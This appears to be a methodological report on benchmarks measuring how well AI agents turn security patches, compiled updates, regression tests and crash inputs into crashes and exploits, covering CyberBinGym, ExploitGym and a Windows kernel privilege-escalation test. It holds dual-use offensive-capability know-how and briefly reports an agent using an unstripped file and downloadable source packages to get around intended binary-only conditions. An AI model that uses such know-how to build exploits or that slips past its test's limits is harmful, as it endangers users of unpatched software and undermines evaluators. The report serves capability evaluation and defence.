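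In another case, the missing information was in a different part of the kernel. The flaw appeared only if the kernel selected a kind of encryption code that puts requests in a queue. Most of the agents looked only at the definitions of the encryption functions and never learned that the kernel could choose between kinds of code. In one run, Codex Max read the code behind those definitions, found the condition and triggered the flaw. That run used a simplified prompt that left out the advice to analyze the code carefully, so its success may have been partly luck.

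### Diffs that show the wrong fix

In the Netfilter case, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate diff. A benchmark can also supply a diff for the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu found this in 119 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks (7.9%). In 110 of these, the description pointed to the same wrong flaw, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. In the other nine, only the diff was wrong.

Some of the errors come from the database behind the benchmark. In a task for QEMU, which emulates whole computers, the recorded crash is in the code for a virtual network card, but the diff changes how QEMU calculates the address at which it loads a program. CyberGym's crash report for this task has no usable stack trace, so even a level 3 agent would struggle to spot the conflict. In most other tasks with a wrong diff, a level 3 agent could check the diff against the crash trace, but an agent given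 only the diff could not.

Wrong diffs make the diff level look less useful than it is. Suppose correct diffs would raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 80%, but a wrong diff always makes it fail. If 7.9% of the diffs were wrong, the measured rate would be about 74%, and the apparent gain would be 24 points instead of 30. Before using a case, the tester should run the known crash input on a build that contains only the fix in the diff. If that build still crashes, the diff is wrong or incomplete.

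Incomplete fixes can also make an agent fail a task even though it understood the flaw. Ding and Wu judged that 217 of CyberGym's supposedly fixed versions still contain some or all of the original flaw. In rawspeed, a library for reading camera files, the code handles green pixels separately from red and blue ones, and the fix added a missing check only for red and blue. An agent could trigger the flaw through the green pixels, crash both versions and fail the task. Agents that generalize better from a diff are more likely to fail this way.

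### Separating root-cause analysis from input construction

A crash score at the diff level combines two skills: working out why the old code was wrong, and building an input that sets off the flaw. The kernel study suggests that root-cause analysis is often the weaker of the two, but its most direct evidence is 13 cases that people had to read by hand. A tester can collect similar evidence from every run by asking the agent to state the violated condition before its first crash, and by recording whether its inputs ran the changed lines. For a failed run, the combinations would suggest different weaknesses:

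| Stated the right condition | Ran the changed lines | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Root-cause analysis |
| Yes | No | Building an input that gets to the code |
| Yes | Yes | The last details of the trigger, such as size or timing |
| No | No | Unclear, since either problem could have come first |

If almost every input runs the changed lines, as with a check in a shared function, the tester should also record whether the input reached the code where the known crash input fails.

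Helping with one skill at a time would give stronger evidence. Some runs would get the diff plus a correct explanation of the cause, and others the diff plus a harmless input that already runs the changed code. If the explanation raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 80% and the harmless input raised it only to 55%, root-cause analysis would be the agent's main weakness. The explanation has to name the affected object and the violated condition without giving any steps, or it would also supply part of the input. For the Netfilter flaw, one sentence saying that the kernel misuses a chain would test whether the agent failed only because it had identified the wrong object.

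## Tests that give only the compiled update

Closed-source vendors don't publish source diffs, so anyone studying their fixes has to compare the compiled programs from before and after the update. An agent in these tests has to find the fix before it can interpret it, which brings back some of the searching that a source diff removes.

### What compilation removes

A decompiler reconstructs approximate source code from a compiled program. Because compilation removes most names and types, it has to make up labels for whatever has no name. For the invented image decoder, the old code might come out like this:

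```
FUN_00134a20(p1 + 0x48, p2, v3);
```

The patched version might come out like this:

```
if (0x300 < v3) return 0x17;
FUN_00134b10(p1 + 0x48, p2, v3);
```

The new limit is still visible, since 0x300 is hexadecimal for 768. But the agent can't tell from these lines that the code handles a colour palette. The copy function's label changed only because the function moved to a different address.

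Finding those lines is often harder than reading them. A binary comparison tool matches the functions in the two versions and lists the pairs that differ. This list can include many functions whose source is the same, because rebuilding a program with different compiler settings changes their machine code. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) compared two builds of the image library libwebp with no security fix between them, and their tool still reported 727 changed functions.

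The list can also leave out the function that matters. David and Gervais gave a GPT-5.5 agent evidence from 20 Ubuntu security updates, with no advisory, source code or web access. The agent named the right function, or a closely related group of functions, for ten of them. In six of the ten failures, the right function never reached the agent, because the comparison tool missed it or the software that ranked the changes dropped it. For at least four of those six updates, the tool found no changed functions. A tester who saw only the score of 10 out of 20 might blame the model for failures that the other software caused.

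David and Gervais scored the root cause separately, and the agent chose an acceptable label for 11 of the 20 updates, including four where it hadn't located the fix. It had only seven labels to choose from, including "bounds check" and "unknown", so a plausible guess based on the kind of program could be enough. The test also included five pairs of packages with no security fix, and the agent correctly answered "unknown" for all five. Such controls are a good idea, but two of the five pairs contained identical programs, and the agent also answered "unknown" for at least eight of the real security updates.

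### Finding the fix in a Windows update

A Windows update replaces many files, so an analyst must first find the one that contains the fix. *Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025) describes a system from the security company Akamai that starts from the advisory and the whole update. On updates from March to May 2025, it identified the right file 88.6% of the time, the right function 83.9% of the time and the right root cause 71.4% of the time. These percentages come from reports that Dahan selected and checked by hand, and he doesn't say how many there were. Excluding failures of the surrounding tools, he estimates that the model explained about 96% of the flaws correctly when it had the right code. Dividing the raw percentages gives about 85% (71.4 ÷ 83.9).

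In one failed case, the update changed 3,791 functions in the main Windows kernel file, and the advisory was vague. The system chose the wrong function, with only 20% confidence. In another update, Microsoft fixed five similar flaws in the component that draws windows on the screen, and the system named the same function in three of its reports. Each report described a believable flaw, but at most one could have matched its advisory if the flaws were separate. A test on such an update has to check that the agent found the assigned flaw, because finding any of the fixed flaws is easier.

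This problem has probably grown since then. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed 974 flaws across its products, a record at the time, according to CyberScoop. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) gives November's total as roughly 1,093. A score from early 2025 or early 2026 may therefore overstate how easily the same agent would find a given fix in a current update.

Even so, finding the fix can take much less time than writing the exploit. In Elastic Security Labs' *Patch diff to SYSTEM*, a researcher describes using Claude Opus 4.5 on a January 2026 Windows update. The model identified one of the fixed flaws within minutes, but the researcher spent many nights and weekends guiding it to a working exploit. The researcher was new to that part of Windows, which accounts for some of the delay.

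### Anthropic's test on 21 Windows kernel flaws

Xiao and colleagues followed their Firefox test with one on Windows. They chose 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended. Each flaw could let an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it, which security researchers call privilege escalation. The agent received:

- the vulnerable and patched files
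- Microsoft's public debug symbols
- a decompiled copy of the vulnerable file
- a ready-made list of the differences between functions in the two versions
- the advisory, with the type of flaw, its severity and some answers to common questions

It worked on a live Windows machine that the researchers had set up to crash as soon as a program misused kernel memory. It had no network access and ran its code as an ordinary user.

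All of this material was public on the day of the update or easy to produce from public files, so the test fairly imitates an attacker's position. But it can't show how well a model would do with the update alone, because the model also received the advisory and the symbols, and the researchers had already chosen the right file and run the comparison.

The symbols could matter a lot. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, asked GPT-6 Sol to find any flaws it could in 12 parts of the Windows kernel. It found an average of 70 per run with symbols and 44 in the only run without them. The drop came entirely from the code that handles disks and files. Finding unknown flaws also differs from studying a fix, where comparing the old and new binaries already points to particular functions. Still, the result is a good reason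 to treat symbols as a separate material and to test with and without them.

Xiao and colleagues ran each model three times on each flaw and counted a flaw if any run succeeded:

| Model | Crashes (of 21) | Privilege escalations (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. These times exclude about two hours that the researchers' tools spent preparing the decompiled files and comparisons. The crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each, and the eight escalations cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each.

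Opus 4.8 triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but never gained full control. In several runs it gained the ability to read and write kernel memory but couldn't use it to escalate privileges. A test that scores intermediate outcomes, as ExploitBench does, would have recorded this progress, but the table shows zero for both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both had higher crash rates on Windows than in the Firefox test, where agents had the source diff. This doesn't show that source code is useless to an agent, because the Windows agents also had the advisory, the flaws were in very different software, and the grading was different. To grade the Windows crashes, Xiao and colleagues recompiled the agent's program and ran it on a fresh vulnerable machine, then relied on an AI grader to rule out crashes from other causes. They don't describe running it on the patched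 version, which was the central check in the Firefox test. For escalations, the grader also had to confirm that the exploit used the assigned flaw. They don't report how often people agreed with the grader.

### Flaws that Microsoft rated unlikely to be exploited

Microsoft gives each flaw one of four ratings for how likely attackers are to exploit it, from "exploitation detected" to "exploitation unlikely". Of the 21 flaws, 14 had one of the two lowest ratings. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, compared with 5 of the other 7. It also achieved an escalation with one flaw rated "exploitation unlikely".

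Xiao and colleagues argue that the ratings are calibrated to human researchers and may need to change. The 13 crashes are weak evidence for this, because a flaw can be easy to trigger and still very hard to exploit. The escalation is better evidence, but it is only one case, and a flaw rated "unlikely" to be exploited can still be exploitable. The result does show that testers shouldn't use these ratings to sort flaws into easy and hard cases, or drop low-rated flaws on the assumption that no agent could exploit them.

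### CyberBinGym: 100 programs without symbols

CyberBinGym, from November 2026, comes closer to testing the compiled update alone. Its agents get the vulnerable and patched programs, stripped of symbols, and no advisory. Wijayadi and colleagues built the 100 tasks from flaws in 53 open-source projects, most from the same material as CyberGym. The median program has 2,794 functions.

Crash inputs have to pass the differential crash test. For an exploit, the agent has to retrieve a secret from a separate machine running the vulnerable program. The researchers also read the record of the run to check for cheating.

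| Agent | Valid crash inputs | Exploits | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

Wijayadi and colleagues call the first score the rate of "vulnerability recovery", but that name overstates what it measures, because an input can pass by triggering a different flaw that was fixed between the two versions. In one networking task, Kimi pursued a failed internal check while Codex found the intended memory flaw. Codex also ran a fuzzer on 34 of the tasks, so it may have found some crashes without understanding the fix.

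The tests also didn't fully separate binaries from source code. For one task, Codex located the fix partly by using an accompanying file that still had its symbols. Agents could also download packages from the official Ubuntu and Debian repositories, which hold the source code of many open-source projects. Blocking source packages would prevent such downloads, and searching the run records would reveal them.

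Codex and Claude were nearly equal on crashes, but Codex exploited more than three times as many programs as Claude. Wijayadi and colleagues rated the tasks' complexity based on the structure of the program and its fix, but these ratings didn't predict exploit rates. Codex's crash rate fell from 95% on the least complex tasks to 85% on the most complex, while its exploit rate rose from 15% to 27.5%. The rise could be chance, since there were only three successes in the first group and 11 in the second. Larger programs may also give an agent more ways to use a flaw once it has triggered it.

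### What the patched program adds

Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 tasks with only the vulnerable program, then again with both the vulnerable and updated versions, to measure the value of the update. With the update, crashes rose from 11 to 18 and exploits from two to five.

The exploit figures are too small to support a conclusion. In the most favourable case, Codex gained three exploits with the patched program and lost none that it had managed without it, which gives p = 0.25 on an exact test. Any loss would weaken the evidence further. The crash figures look stronger, since seven gains and no losses would give p = 0.016.

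But another experiment in the paper casts doubt on both gains. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks to see how much repeated attempts help.

| Setting | Crashes | Exploits | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable program only | 55% | 10% | $36.59 |
| Both programs, as reported in the comparison | 90% | 25% | $31.42 |
| Repeated attempts: average single run | 68.3% | 11.7% | $35.53 |
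| Repeated attempts: success in any of three runs | 90% | 25% | $106.59 |

The best-of-three results are identical to the results with both programs. The paper's appendices describe the two-program results as coming from one run at maximum reasoning effort. They don't specify whether the two experiments used the same 20 tasks, whether the repeated runs used the same reasoning setting, or how many attempts Codex had with only the vulnerable program.

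If the tasks or settings were different, the match could be a coincidence. The comparison would then be between two separate runs, as described, but Codex's results vary so much between runs that a single run per setting is weak evidence.

The figures with both programs may also be best-of-three results, compared with a single attempt using the vulnerable program alone. If so, a fair comparison would use the average single run. Crashes would then rise from 55% to 68.3% and exploits from 10% to 11.7%, and almost all of the cost saving would disappear.

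Alternatively, the reported run could be one of the three, with the other two solving nothing that it had missed. In that case the other two runs averaged 57.5% for crashes and 5% for exploits, which is no real improvement on having only the vulnerable program. This would take a lot of luck, however. The published averages imply that Codex triggered nine of the flaws in all three runs, five in two runs and four in just one. If the three runs were equally capable, the chance that one particular run would include all 18 is

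(2/3)⁵ × (1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.0016,

or about one in 600.

The patched program may well help Codex trigger flaws, but the gain could be as small as 13 points, which chance could easily produce with 20 tasks. The comparison is not good evidence that the patched program helps with exploits. Wijayadi and colleagues could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the result of every run with its task number and settings. A new test should use the same number of attempts at both levels, and at least three, because Codex's successes are so irregular.

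Their comparison of reasoning effort is more reliable, although it uses the same disputed figures. With no reasoning, Codex triggered six of the 20 flaws (30%) and exploited none. Even the 68.3% average is more than twice that crash rate. A tester who changed both the reasoning setting and the information level could therefore mistake the effect of one for the other.

### How the successful runs used the patch

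Wijayadi and colleagues also examined the records of all 26 successful exploits in the main test, 20 by Codex and six by Claude. In 17 of them, differences between the two versions led the agent directly to the flaw it exploited. In one, Codex noticed that a function for handling fonts had changed, compared the two versions and found a missing length check.

In seven runs, all by Codex, the patch influenced the search but didn't reveal the flaw that the agent eventually used. In three of them, the patch led Codex to a part of the program where a different flaw proved useful. In the other four, Codex found the patched flaw, decided it was too weak to exploit and looked elsewhere. In the remaining two runs, both by Claude, the records didn't show whether the patch had helped.

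This audit is better evidence that agents use the update than the 20-task comparison is, because it traces specific steps from a changed function to an exploit. But it covers only successes, so it can't show how often the patch misled agents or whether they would have found the same flaws without it. GPT-5.6 assigned the labels and was also the model in 20 of the 26 runs, so people should check at least a sample of the labels.

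The audit also affects how the exploit score should be interpreted. In at least seven of Codex's 20 successes, the agent exploited a flaw that the patch had not led it to. A benchmark that required the intended flaw, as ExploitGym's judges do, would probably reject those runs. They should count in a measure of how dangerous it is to leave old software running, since the attacker gets in either way. Only the 17 direct cases are clear examples of exploits that relied on what the update revealed.

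### Adding a description to the binaries

An advisory might help most when the agent has no source code. To test this, Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex and Kimi both versions of the program in 50 tasks, with and without a description of the flaw.

| Agent | Crashes without description | Crashes with description | Exploits without description | Exploits with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 45 | 43 | 12 | 10 |
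| Kimi | 32 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

Codex did slightly worse with the description and Kimi slightly better. Each change was three tasks or fewer, a difference that repeated runs of the same agent could easily produce.

Some individual cases do show a benefit. On a task involving the compression library Zstandard, with a description that identified code for an old file format, Kimi produced its only exploit in 2.6 hours for $9.39. Without the description, it spent 10.7 hours and $56.30 on other ideas and didn't even find a valid crash. But a single success could be luck, and in the main test Codex exploited the same flaw without a description.

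The result is weak evidence of how useful advisories are in general, because both agents already had the patched program, which may have shown them where the flaw was. Codex also triggered 90% of the flaws without the advisory, so the advisory could have helped with at most five more. It could be much more useful to an agent that has only the vulnerable program. To measure what the advisory itself contributes, a tester would need to compare such agents with and without it.

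### Protections and repeated attempts

The programs in the main test lacked several protections that modern compilers normally add. Wijayadi and colleagues switched on standard protections, rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, and ran Codex on them again. It triggered 15 of the flaws and exploited two.

The fall from 20 exploits to two exaggerates the effect of the protections. The researchers chose these tasks because Codex had just succeeded on them, and it often fails when it repeats a task. In the repeated-attempts experiment, the published averages imply that Codex exploited three tasks in one run out of three, two tasks in two runs, and none in all three. After a successful run, another run on the same task therefore had about a 29% chance of success. At that rate, repeating the 20 tasks on unchanged programs would have produced about six exploits. This estimate rests on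 only five tasks, but it suggests that the protections caused a much smaller drop, from about six exploits to two. Wijayadi and colleagues also say that variation between runs contributed to the difference.

The same caution applies to comparisons between information levels. If a tester gives an agent the compiled update only for flaws it has already exploited with the source diff, the score will fall even if the missing source code makes no difference. The tester needs to rerun the failures too, or repeat both levels on the whole set.

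### Binaries against source code

None of these studies tested the same agent on the same flaws both with a source diff and with only the compiled update, so they don't measure how much the lack of source code hinders an agent. The closest evidence comes from 41 flaws that appear in both CyberBinGym and ExploitGym. ExploitGym agents, which had the source code, a description, a crash input and a stack trace, retrieved the secret on 18. CyberBinGym's three agents exploited nine between them, all among those 18.

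Most of the gap arises after the agent has found a crash. Codex failed to exploit ten of the 18 flaws in CyberBinGym, but it had produced a valid crash input for nine of those ten. In some cases it had triggered a flaw that gave it no useful control, while the ExploitGym agent had found a better one nearby. Source code may help an agent turn a crash into an exploit by showing how the program arranges and reuses its memory. The two benchmarks also used different environments and scoring rules, so source code may not explain the whole gap.

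A controlled test would have to separate the two uses of a patched program, showing the agent where the code changed and letting it check its inputs. The tester could do this with four versions of each task:

| Version | Can study the changes | Can check inputs on the fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable program only | No | No |
| Plus a decompiled listing of the changed functions | Yes | No |
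| Plus a service that runs inputs on the fixed program | No | Yes |
| Plus both | Yes | Yes |

The service should report only whether the fixed program crashed, and it shouldn't let the agent download that program. If the listing raises an agent's crash rate more than the service does, the agent mainly needed help finding and understanding the flaw. If the service raises it more, the agent mainly needed help recognizing which of its crashes came from the right flaw.

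## Tests that add the regression test

Open-source developers often publish a regression test with a fix, so an attacker who downloads the commit gets the test too. The test is the hardest material to place among the information levels because it may or may not contain an input that triggers the flaw. An advisory rarely contains such an input, while a crash input always triggers the flaw.

### Four kinds of regression test

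The fix to the invented image decoder rejects any colour palette longer than 768 bytes. Its developers could have added any of these tests:

| Kind | Invented test | Result on the vulnerable build | What it adds to the diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash input | Decode the reporter's file, which has a 40,000-byte palette | A crash | A complete input |
| Reduced trigger | Build a tiny image with a 769-byte palette and expect the new error | A one-byte overflow, probably with no visible sign | The file structure and a value that breaks the rule |
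| Behaviour check | Build an image with a 768-byte palette and expect it to decode | Correct decoding | The file structure and the largest valid value |
| Setup | Build an image with a 12-byte palette and expect the right colours | Correct decoding | The file structure |

A tester who treats all four as one level will get a result that depends mostly on the mix of tests. To avoid this, the tester can sort them before running any agent:

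1. Submit the test unchanged to the benchmark's own success check. If it passes, it is a crash input.
2. If it fails, run it on a vulnerable build with a sanitizer and debugging checks, and on a copy that logs every violation of the fix's new rule (here, every palette longer than 768 bytes). If either build reports the flaw, the test is a reduced trigger.
3. If neither does, have two people read the test separately. If its values or expected results give away the rule, it is a behaviour check.
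4. If they don't, but the test runs the changed lines, it is setup. A test that never runs those lines probably concerns something else, and the tester can leave it out.

A commit with several tests takes the category of its most revealing one. Step 2 won't work for every flaw, because some rules are hard to turn into a logged check. In those cases, people have to judge whether the test triggers the flaw.

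The category also depends on the build. In one ExploitGym case, a five-line input sets off an internal check in V8's debug build, a version with extra checks for developers, but causes an ordinary JavaScript error on the release build. A benchmark that scores debug builds would class it as a crash input, while one that scores release builds would class it as a reduced trigger. GPT-5.4 still developed the input into code execution on a release build with several defences switched off.

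### Crash inputs recovered from tests

ExploitGym provides good evidence that some published tests contain everything needed to trigger a flaw. Many of its V8 flaws come from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, which keeps its crash inputs private. Wang, Schiller and colleagues therefore took the unit tests from the commits that fixed these flaws and ran them on vulnerable builds. They used the tests that triggered a flaw as crash inputs, so keeping the fuzzer's own inputs private did little to protect those flaws once the tests were public.

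The paper doesn't report what share of the tests worked. The researchers started with 403 V8 candidates and kept 185, but both numbers include flaws that people had reported with their own crash inputs. Some candidates may also have failed because the researchers couldn't identify the right vulnerable version.

ExploitGym lets a tester supply or withhold the patch and the crash input separately. In the ClusterFuzz cases, however, the full fixing commit includes a test that contains the crash input, so a tester who supplies the commit also reveals the crash input. This can undermine an experiment meant to withhold it. The tester can vary the two independently only after removing the test from the commit.

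### ExploitBench and the Firefox study

Lee and Brumley acknowledge that in many of ExploitBench's fixes, the test left in the commit triggers a basic capability. They considered removing these tests by hand but thought it cleaner to use each commit in full. The agents also have the repository's history up to and including the fix, so removing the test only from the diff would not have hidden it.

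This weakens the benchmark's claim to supply no reference crash input. The claim is literally true because the agent gets no separate file, but where a fix's test triggers the flaw, the agent effectively has a crash input. Lee and Brumley don't report how many of the 41 fixes this affects, so readers can't tell how many crashes required the agent to build an input from the diff.

Few of the regression tests seem to earn crash credit when submitted unchanged. If most did, even weak models could have earned it by submitting them, but the two weakest reached the crash tier on only five or six flaws. Some tests may crash only debug builds, while ExploitBench's crash checks use release builds with a sanitizer. Others may rely on internal V8 functions that work only with a special option, which the prompt warns agents about. The weak models may also have failed to submit tests that would have worked.

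Someone could check this without a model by submitting each fix's tests, unchanged, to the public grader and counting the passes. An agent could reach that count just by copying the tests, so it would be a baseline for the crash score. Any benchmark that leaves tests in its diffs should publish the count.

Xiao and colleagues removed the regression tests from the diffs in their Firefox study, so its crash counts are better evidence than ExploitBench's of whether AI can build an input from a fix. They don't say how many of the 18 diffs had a test to remove, though few should have under Mozilla's rules at the time.

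### When projects publish their tests

The version of Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* in the Firefox 149 source code told developers to withhold tests for a security fix until a release containing the fix had been out for at least four weeks, unless the flaw had never reached a release. The median wait between fix and release in Xiao and colleagues' sample was 19 days, so a test would typically have appeared at least 47 days after the fix.

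The same guide told developers to keep security details out of commit messages and, if a fix looked obvious, to consider combining it with unrelated work in the same area. An attacker watching Firefox's code in early 2026 would therefore usually have had a diff with no test and little explanation, which is close to what Xiao and colleagues gave their agents.

Mozilla has since relaxed the rule. The current *Fixing Security Bugs* explains that, because of AI tools, separating the tests is often no longer worth a developer's effort. It recommends separating them only when a flaw is unusually hard to work out from the patch or to trigger. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* adds that AI tools can now find the root cause behind most fixes and how to trigger the flaw, so Mozilla relies mainly on shipping fixes quickly. Its security team can still ask a developer to publish the tests later,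 but most fixes no longer need the team's approval. The main exception is fixes for flaws that let a process handling web content attack the browser's main process.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, usually publishes the regression test with the fix. Its *Life of a Security Issue* says that fixes should generally include one, though developers can add it later in limited cases where a JavaScript sample easily triggers the flaw. The description of the change doesn't need to hide that it fixes a security flaw. In *Mind the patch gap*, Ressler (2023) argued that hiding this wouldn't work because attackers would find a way around it. The original bug report, which may contain the reporter's crash input, normally becomes public 14 weeks after the fix.

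V8's instructions for writing regression tests are stricter than Chromium's general policy. By default, they require a working reproducer with every bug fix, and they call for tests built around the root cause instead of a fuzzer's output. Such a test may show the flaw more clearly than the fuzzer's file would, so newer V8 tests could help an agent more than older ones.

sec.today, a security news site, describes two V8 fixes from the same week in April 2021 whose commits included regression tests. Each time, someone published an exploit sample based on the test before the fix had reached Chrome's stable version. These cases don't show whether people could have written the exploits from the diff alone.

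For the Linux kernel, a crash input may be public without any regression test. Google's syzbot tests the kernel automatically and publishes reports of the flaws it finds. Wang, Schiller and colleagues selected reports that included a short C program to trigger the flaw, and used these programs as ExploitGym's crash inputs. An attacker studying the fix for such a flaw could start with both the diff and a crash input.

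The information level that matches an attacker's position on the day of the fix therefore depends on the project and the date:

| Target | Closest match on the day of the fix |
|---|---|
| Firefox under the earlier rule | Diff without the test |
| Firefox under the current rule | Full commit, often with the test |
| Chromium and V8 | Full commit, usually with the test |
| Linux flaws with a public syzbot program | Diff and crash input |

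The safest way to reproduce that position is to give the agent exactly what the public repository and bug tracker contained on that date. A copy downloaded later may include tests that the developers initially held back. For Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026, the four-week wait ended on 24 March, before Xiao and colleagues published their study in June.

### The missing comparison

ExploitBench, the Firefox study and ExploitGym's published results all lack a comparison of the same agent on the same flaws with and without the regression test.

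Splitting ExploitBench's results by whether each fix included a test would be an easy but unreliable substitute, because developers don't decide at random whether to include one. Chromium lets them delay the test when a flaw is easy to trigger from JavaScript, so the flaws fixed without tests may include some of the easiest. Mozilla's current rule recommends holding back tests for the hardest flaws, which would have the opposite effect. The split could therefore make tests look useless for Chromium and very helpful for Mozilla, even if they helped equally in both.

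A controlled experiment could use 60 recent fixes from after the models' training data ended. In 30 of them the test would be a reduced trigger, and in the other 30 a behaviour check. Fixes whose test is already a crash input don't belong in this experiment, since an agent could pass by copying it. Each agent would attempt every flaw in fresh runs under four conditions:

- **Diff only:** the fix with all its tests removed, both from the diff and from the repository.
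- **Diff and setup:** the same diff plus a version of the test with harmless values, such as a 12-byte palette.
- **Diff and condition:** the same diff plus one sentence stating the rule that the old code broke, with no example input.
- **Diff and full test:** the same diff plus the developers' original test.

An input would count as a success if it passed the differential crash test and a later check confirmed that it triggered the intended flaw. The tester would score exploits separately. The budget and access to the fixed build and commit message would have to be the same in all four conditions.

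Each explanation of why an agent fails with only the diff predicts a different pattern of crash rates:

| Main difficulty with the diff alone | Gain from setup | Gain from condition | Gain from full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building an input that reaches the code | Large | Small | About the same as from setup |
| Understanding the flaw | Small | Large | About the same as from condition |
| Both | Small | Small | Much larger than either |
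| Something the test doesn't supply, such as precise timing | None | None | None |

If the full test helps much more when it is a reduced trigger than when it is a behaviour check, the agent is probably adapting a nearly finished input. That would be a useful skill, but it would be little evidence of whether the agent understood the fix.

Mozilla's reasoning for relaxing its rule also implies that a strong agent should trigger most of the flaws with the diff alone and gain little from the test. In the Firefox study, Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, which fits that prediction and leaves room for only four more successes. But Claude Opus 4.5 triggered only two, so the test could still help weaker agents a great deal. The experiment therefore needs at least one strong and one weaker model. It should also record how long each success takes, because the test could save a strong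 agent hours even if it doesn't change whether the agent succeeds.

Mozilla's exception can be tested too. If developers can recognize which flaws are hard to work out or trigger, the regression tests they hold back should help agents more than the ones they publish immediately. Both kinds eventually become public, so an evaluator could collect enough of each and compare how much each kind helps.

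With five runs per condition and two agents, the experiment would take 60 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 2,400 runs, about as many as the 2,337 in ExploitBench. That is still a small sample for detecting modest effects. If the tester counted each flaw only as solved or unsolved, getting p below 0.05 would require at least six of the 30 flaws in a group to change from failure to success, a gain of 20 percentage points, with none changing the other way (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). Comparing the share of successful runs for each flaw would make smaller gains easier to detect.

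## Tests that supply a crash input

An agent that starts with a crash input can trigger the flaw immediately. This spares it the two main obstacles at the earlier levels, finding the vulnerable code and building an input that reaches it. It still has to work out what the flaw lets an attacker do and turn it into an exploit.

For the invented image decoder, the crash input would be the reporter's file with the 40,000-byte palette. Running it shows only that the old version crashes. The agent then has to find out how far past the 768 bytes the decoder can write, whether the file controls what it writes, and what the program keeps in that memory. The agent may find that the flaw can only stop the program.

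The agent also still has to do some root-cause analysis, because an input can crash a program without showing why. A file from a fuzzer may be malformed in several ways, and the program may crash long after the mistake that caused it. But the agent can change one part of the file at a time and check whether the crash still happens, which is usually easier than working out the trigger from a diff.

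An agent given a crash input may still have to do some of the work of triggering the flaw, because an input that a fuzzer found with a sanitizer on may have no visible effect without one. In the V8 case where the input set off a check only in the debug build, GPT-5.4 had to work out what the flaw depended on and write a new input that triggered it on the release build. Testers should therefore run every crash input on the exact build the agent will attack, and report cases with no visible effect separately.

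### How ExploitGym sets up its cases

ExploitGym is the main test at this level. For each of its 898 flaws, the agent gets the vulnerable source code, the build scripts, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a crash input. The secret is on a separate target that the agent can attack repeatedly and reset. In the main runs, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw. Standard defences were switched off, and network access was limited mostly to installing software packages.

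| Domain | Cases | Where the crash inputs came from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | Fuzzing, or Claude Opus 4.6 for flaws found in other ways |
| V8 | 185 | Unit tests published with fixes, or attachments to bug reports |
| Linux kernel | 193 | syzbot's programs, or cut-down versions of KernelCTF exploits |

These inputs probably differ in how much they help. A cut-down exploit may be a better starting point than a fuzzer's output, even after Wang, Schiller and colleagues removed the later steps, because it was originally written by someone who knew how to use the flaw. They don't separate the kernel results by source, so the size of this effect is unknown.

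These tests withhold the patch by default to make the conditions realistic. This matches the situation of someone who has found a crash but has no fix to study. An attacker working on an n-day usually has the patch but no crash input.

ExploitGym's materials are configurable, so it could support a graded test. However, Wang, Schiller and colleagues report results only for the default set, which includes a crash input. This is true of both the first version of the paper and the copy a co-author posted for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The results therefore can't show how much the crash input helped.

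### Results by domain

A success in this table is a run that retrieved the secret through the intended flaw. The last column also includes runs that retrieved it another way.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All successes (898) | Secrets retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
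| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

Mythos Preview exploited 20.6% of the flaws in ordinary programs and 20.5% of those in V8, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both had slightly higher success rates on V8. Wang, Schiller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that V8 is substantially harder to exploit. The raw counts are higher for ordinary programs mainly because the benchmark has almost three times as many cases from them as from V8.

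The kernel does look harder, with success rates of 6.2% for Mythos Preview and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. Even these rates are an imperfect comparison of difficulty, because the share of flaws that anyone could exploit may differ between domains. In V8, agents succeeded more often on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by Google's fuzzer. Wang, Schiller and colleagues attribute this to people reporting more serious flaws, which are more often clearly useful to an attacker.

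Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 may be partly due to the test set-up. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, who ran the Mythos Preview trials, write that all models received identical prompts. Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also had a file of additional instructions.

A shorter time limit would have made Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview look more alike. In separate six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

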